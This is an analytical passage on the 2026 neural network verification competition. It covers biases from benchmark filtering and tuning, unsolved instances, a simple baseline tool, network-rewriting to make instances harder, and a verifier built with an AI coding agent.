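Proposers rarely choose instances at random. The α,β-CROWN team, for example, filtered three of its benchmarks to remove images that basic CROWN bounds could already prove robust.

Filtering saves computing time and leaves instances on which tools can differ, but it also changes what the results mean. Suppose basic bounds prove 600 of 1,000 images robust, and a better method proves another 200. The better method handles 80% of all images, but only 50% of the 400 that remain after filtering. The solved share in a filtered benchmark therefore does not measure how many images in the original dataset a verifier can handle.

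The first effect of filtering with CROWN is to disadvantage tools built on CROWN, because the proposers discard the instances on which those tools would have scored easily. A tool with quite different bounds might have failed to solve some of those instances.

Kaulen's benchmark has a similar bias because he chose instances by α,β-CROWN's running time, including 18 that it had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds. If two equally good verifiers each fail on a different 10% of images, and a proposer selects images on which the first one failed, the second will look much better. α,β-CROWN still came first on this benchmark, so its result is more impressive than the score suggests.

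If proposers keep only the instances that are difficult but manageable for the leading approach, they measure progress along that approach. Their benchmarks are likely to omit problems that it cannot be applied to at all, because no tool scores on a benchmark without any solved instances.

### Tuning tools to benchmarks

All but one of the 24 regular benchmarks had already appeared in 2025, some with new instances. Teams could download the networks, the earlier properties and every tool's results. They may not have known the exact instances, because many benchmarks generate these from a random seed. In 2025, teams also had to choose their tools' settings before the final test sets became public. But a new seed usually selects different images for the same network, so settings chosen for that network still help.

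Several teams say they adjust their tools for the competition. NNV's developers choose the method according to the benchmark. PyRAT's developers wrote in 2025 that they could select different modes and ways of representing sets for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate competition version of its tool and asks people to use it only to reproduce the competition's results. NeuralSAT's team says its tool runs on all the benchmarks without any tuning.

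An engineer with a new network doesn't have last year's results or a team of developers to help find good settings, so a tool that ranks first with expert settings may not be the best choice with default ones. Kaulen says he entered SuperSimple partly because advanced verifiers are hard to configure, and the organisers list less tuning among their ideas for future editions.

### How much is left to solve

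In 2026 at least one tool solved every instance in 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks, leaving aside ACT's result on the vision transformers. The table shows how many tools managed this and what share SuperSimple solved:

| Benchmark | Tools that solved everything | Solved by SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 9 | 25% |
| Collins RUL | 7 | none |
| Dist Shift | 6 | 85% |
| TLL Verify Bench | 5 | none |
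| SAT ReLU | 4 | 65% |
| ACAS Xu | 3 | 49% |
| cersyve | 3 | 50% |
| safeNLP | 2 | 76% |
| Relusplitter | 2 | 43% |
| LSNC-ReLU | 2 | none |
| MalBeWare | 1 | 99% |
| NN4Sys | 1 | 13% |
| VGGNet16 | 1 | none |

These benchmarks are not all easy. On LSNC-ReLU, two tools solved all 80 instances, but the third-best solved only nine. The benchmark no longer separates the two leaders, but it still shows how far behind the others are. LinearizeNN separates few tools, because nine of them tie. The organisers dropped the speed bonus, so a faster tool no longer earns extra points on either benchmark.

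Adding up the best tool's result on each benchmark gives 3,165 solved instances out of 3,373, so there are at most 208 that no tool solved, again excluding ACT's transformer results. Five image classifier benchmarks account for 189 of these: 77 from the vision transformers, 40 from CIFAR-100, 28 from CORA, and 22 each from TinyImageNet and Challenging Certified Training. If the benchmarks stayed the same, the leading tools could show progress almost only on the robustness of image classifiers.

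#### A baseline that anyone can run

SuperSimple shows how much of the competition requires advanced methods. Kaulen entered it partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. He argues that a benchmark is of little value for measuring further progress if this simple tool solves almost all of it.

It solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances (46%), but 823 of those it solved were in safeNLP. Without that benchmark, it solved 32%. Its solve rate averaged over the benchmarks, as in the official scoring, was 29%.

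Only MalBeWare is clearly too easy by Kaulen's criterion. CORA comes close, because SuperSimple solved 147 of its instances and the best tools solved only five more. The remaining 28 are either very hard or need more time than the short limit allows, so CORA has many easy instances, some very hard ones and few in between.

The baseline probably underestimates what simple methods can do. SuperSimple found none of the 17 counterexamples in Collins RUL, although eight other tools found all of them, and one of those, SobolBox, only samples and optimises. SuperSimple also found none in TLL Verify Bench, where most tools found all 12. An ordinary attack should find at least some of these, so SuperSimple may have had trouble loading the files.

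### Making old instances harder

Li and Nguyen argue that many instances in the field's benchmarks are too easy or too hard to show differences between modern verifiers, and that the networks are too similar. Their program, ReluSplitter, rewrites the network in an existing instance so that it computes the same function but is harder to verify.

It does this by making neurons unstable. A neuron is stable if it is always active or always inactive over the allowed inputs, so the verifier never has to split on it.

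A simple identity illustrates how a stable neuron can become unstable. Suppose the input z of a neuron always lies between 1 and 3. The neuron is always active and returns z. The same value can also be written as:

*z = max(0, z − 2) − max(0, 2 − z) + 2*

If z is 2.5, for example, this gives 0.5 − 0 + 2 = 2.5. But each of the two new neurons is active for some values of z and inactive for others. CROWN bounds each with straight lines. The best upper line parallel to z is now z + 0.5, whereas the original neuron had no error. These errors add up over many replacements. A verifier can remove them by splitting at z = 2, but every split adds work.

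The competition's Relusplitter benchmark includes both original instances and rewritten ones, which have three times the original time limit. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, so the rewritten ones were not too hard for the best tools. The benchmark still distinguishes among the other tools, with NeuralSAT and ACT each solving 108, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and SuperSimple 52.

Harder instances of this kind are useful for testing verifiers, but a proof about the rewritten network gives an engineer no more information than a proof about the original would. Tool authors could also learn to recognise and undo the rewriting. Their tools would then solve more instances without getting better at verifying networks that people actually train.

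### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck came second in its first year, with 2,278.6 points to the winner's 2,344.0. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it with Claude Code, mostly using Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. They say it combines bound propagation, several ways of representing sets of values, integer programming and CROWN-style optimisation of the lines that bound each ReLU. They describe its GPU branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new".

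Most of these ingredients come from earlier research. α,β-CROWN builds on publications dating back to 2018, and two experts using an AI agent turned much of the same literature into a competitive tool in two months. Bak had also developed nnenum, which finished eleventh in 2026, so he knew the field and the competition well. The result does not show that someone without this experience could have done the same.

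Public benchmarks suit this way of working because an agent can change the program, run it on thousands of old instances, compare its answers with the published ones and try again. This helps it find bugs, but it can also produce a program that is good at these benchmarks in particular. If Vibecheck had been fitted closely to the old benchmarks, it should do noticeably worse on new ones.

Three of the new benchmarks of 2026 contain true properties as well as false ones: Challenging Certified Training, Isomorphic ACAS Xu and Adaptive Cruise Control Non-Linear. The table compares two tools with α,β-CROWN on these and on the 23 older regular benchmarks:

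| Instances solved | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 older benchmarks | 3,126 | 3,075 (98% of the winner's) | 2,663 (85%) |
| Three new benchmarks | 138 | 120 (87%) | 105 (76%) |

Vibecheck falls 11 percentage points further behind on the new benchmarks, but PyRAT, an established tool that also took part in 2025, falls nine points further behind. The new benchmarks are probably harder for every tool except α,β-CROWN, and these figures are weak evidence that Vibecheck depends on familiar problems more than other tools do. With only three benchmarks and 160 instances, though, this comparison could easily miss a moderate difference.

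Coding agents make it easy to fit a strong verifier to a particular set of benchmarks, which was hard when building one took a team years. A high score on public instances therefore becomes weaker evidence of how a tool will do elsewhere. Future editions of the competition could respond by holding back some networks, not just some images, until the teams have submitted their tools.

### Criticism and planned changes

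In 2025, Cordeiro and colleagues, several of whom organise the competition or build its tools, argued that researchers had concentrated on efficient algorithms and tools and neglected support from programming languages. The scoring rewards the same priorities, because a tool earns points for settling a query but nobody earns any for making the property easier to write correctly or for checking that it means what the engineer intended.

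VNN-LIB 2.0 has since addressed part of this criticism. But until VNN-COMP fully moves to the new format, which is planned for 2027, a tool can still earn every point in the main ranking using files in the old format.

Ladner and colleagues also propose a batch-processing mode. The organisers currently restart each tool for every instance. Start-up takes between 0.9 and 10.9 seconds, and they adjust the time limits to account for it. A tool that received a whole batch could load the network once and perhaps reuse calculations between images. This would be closer to how an engineer measures certified accuracy on thousands of test images.

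Another idea is to include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. The current totals cannot do this, because they measure each tool against the best tool of the same edition. If every verifier solved twice as many instances, all the scores could stay the same. For example, the NeuralSAT team submitted the same version of its code in 2025 and 2026, but the tool fell from second place with 89% of the possible points to fourth with 72%. Stronger competitors, new benchmarks and the stricter check of counterexamples may all have contributed, and the totals do not show how much each did.

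A benchmark for tracking progress would have to keep the same networks, properties, time limits and hardware for several years, and the organisers would report the number of solved instances without scaling. Teams would then have years to tune their tools to the fixed problems, which the organisers want to reduce. The organisers could keep the instances secret, but then outsiders could not check the results. Alternatively, they could train new networks each year by the same procedure, though some editions would then be slightly harder than others.
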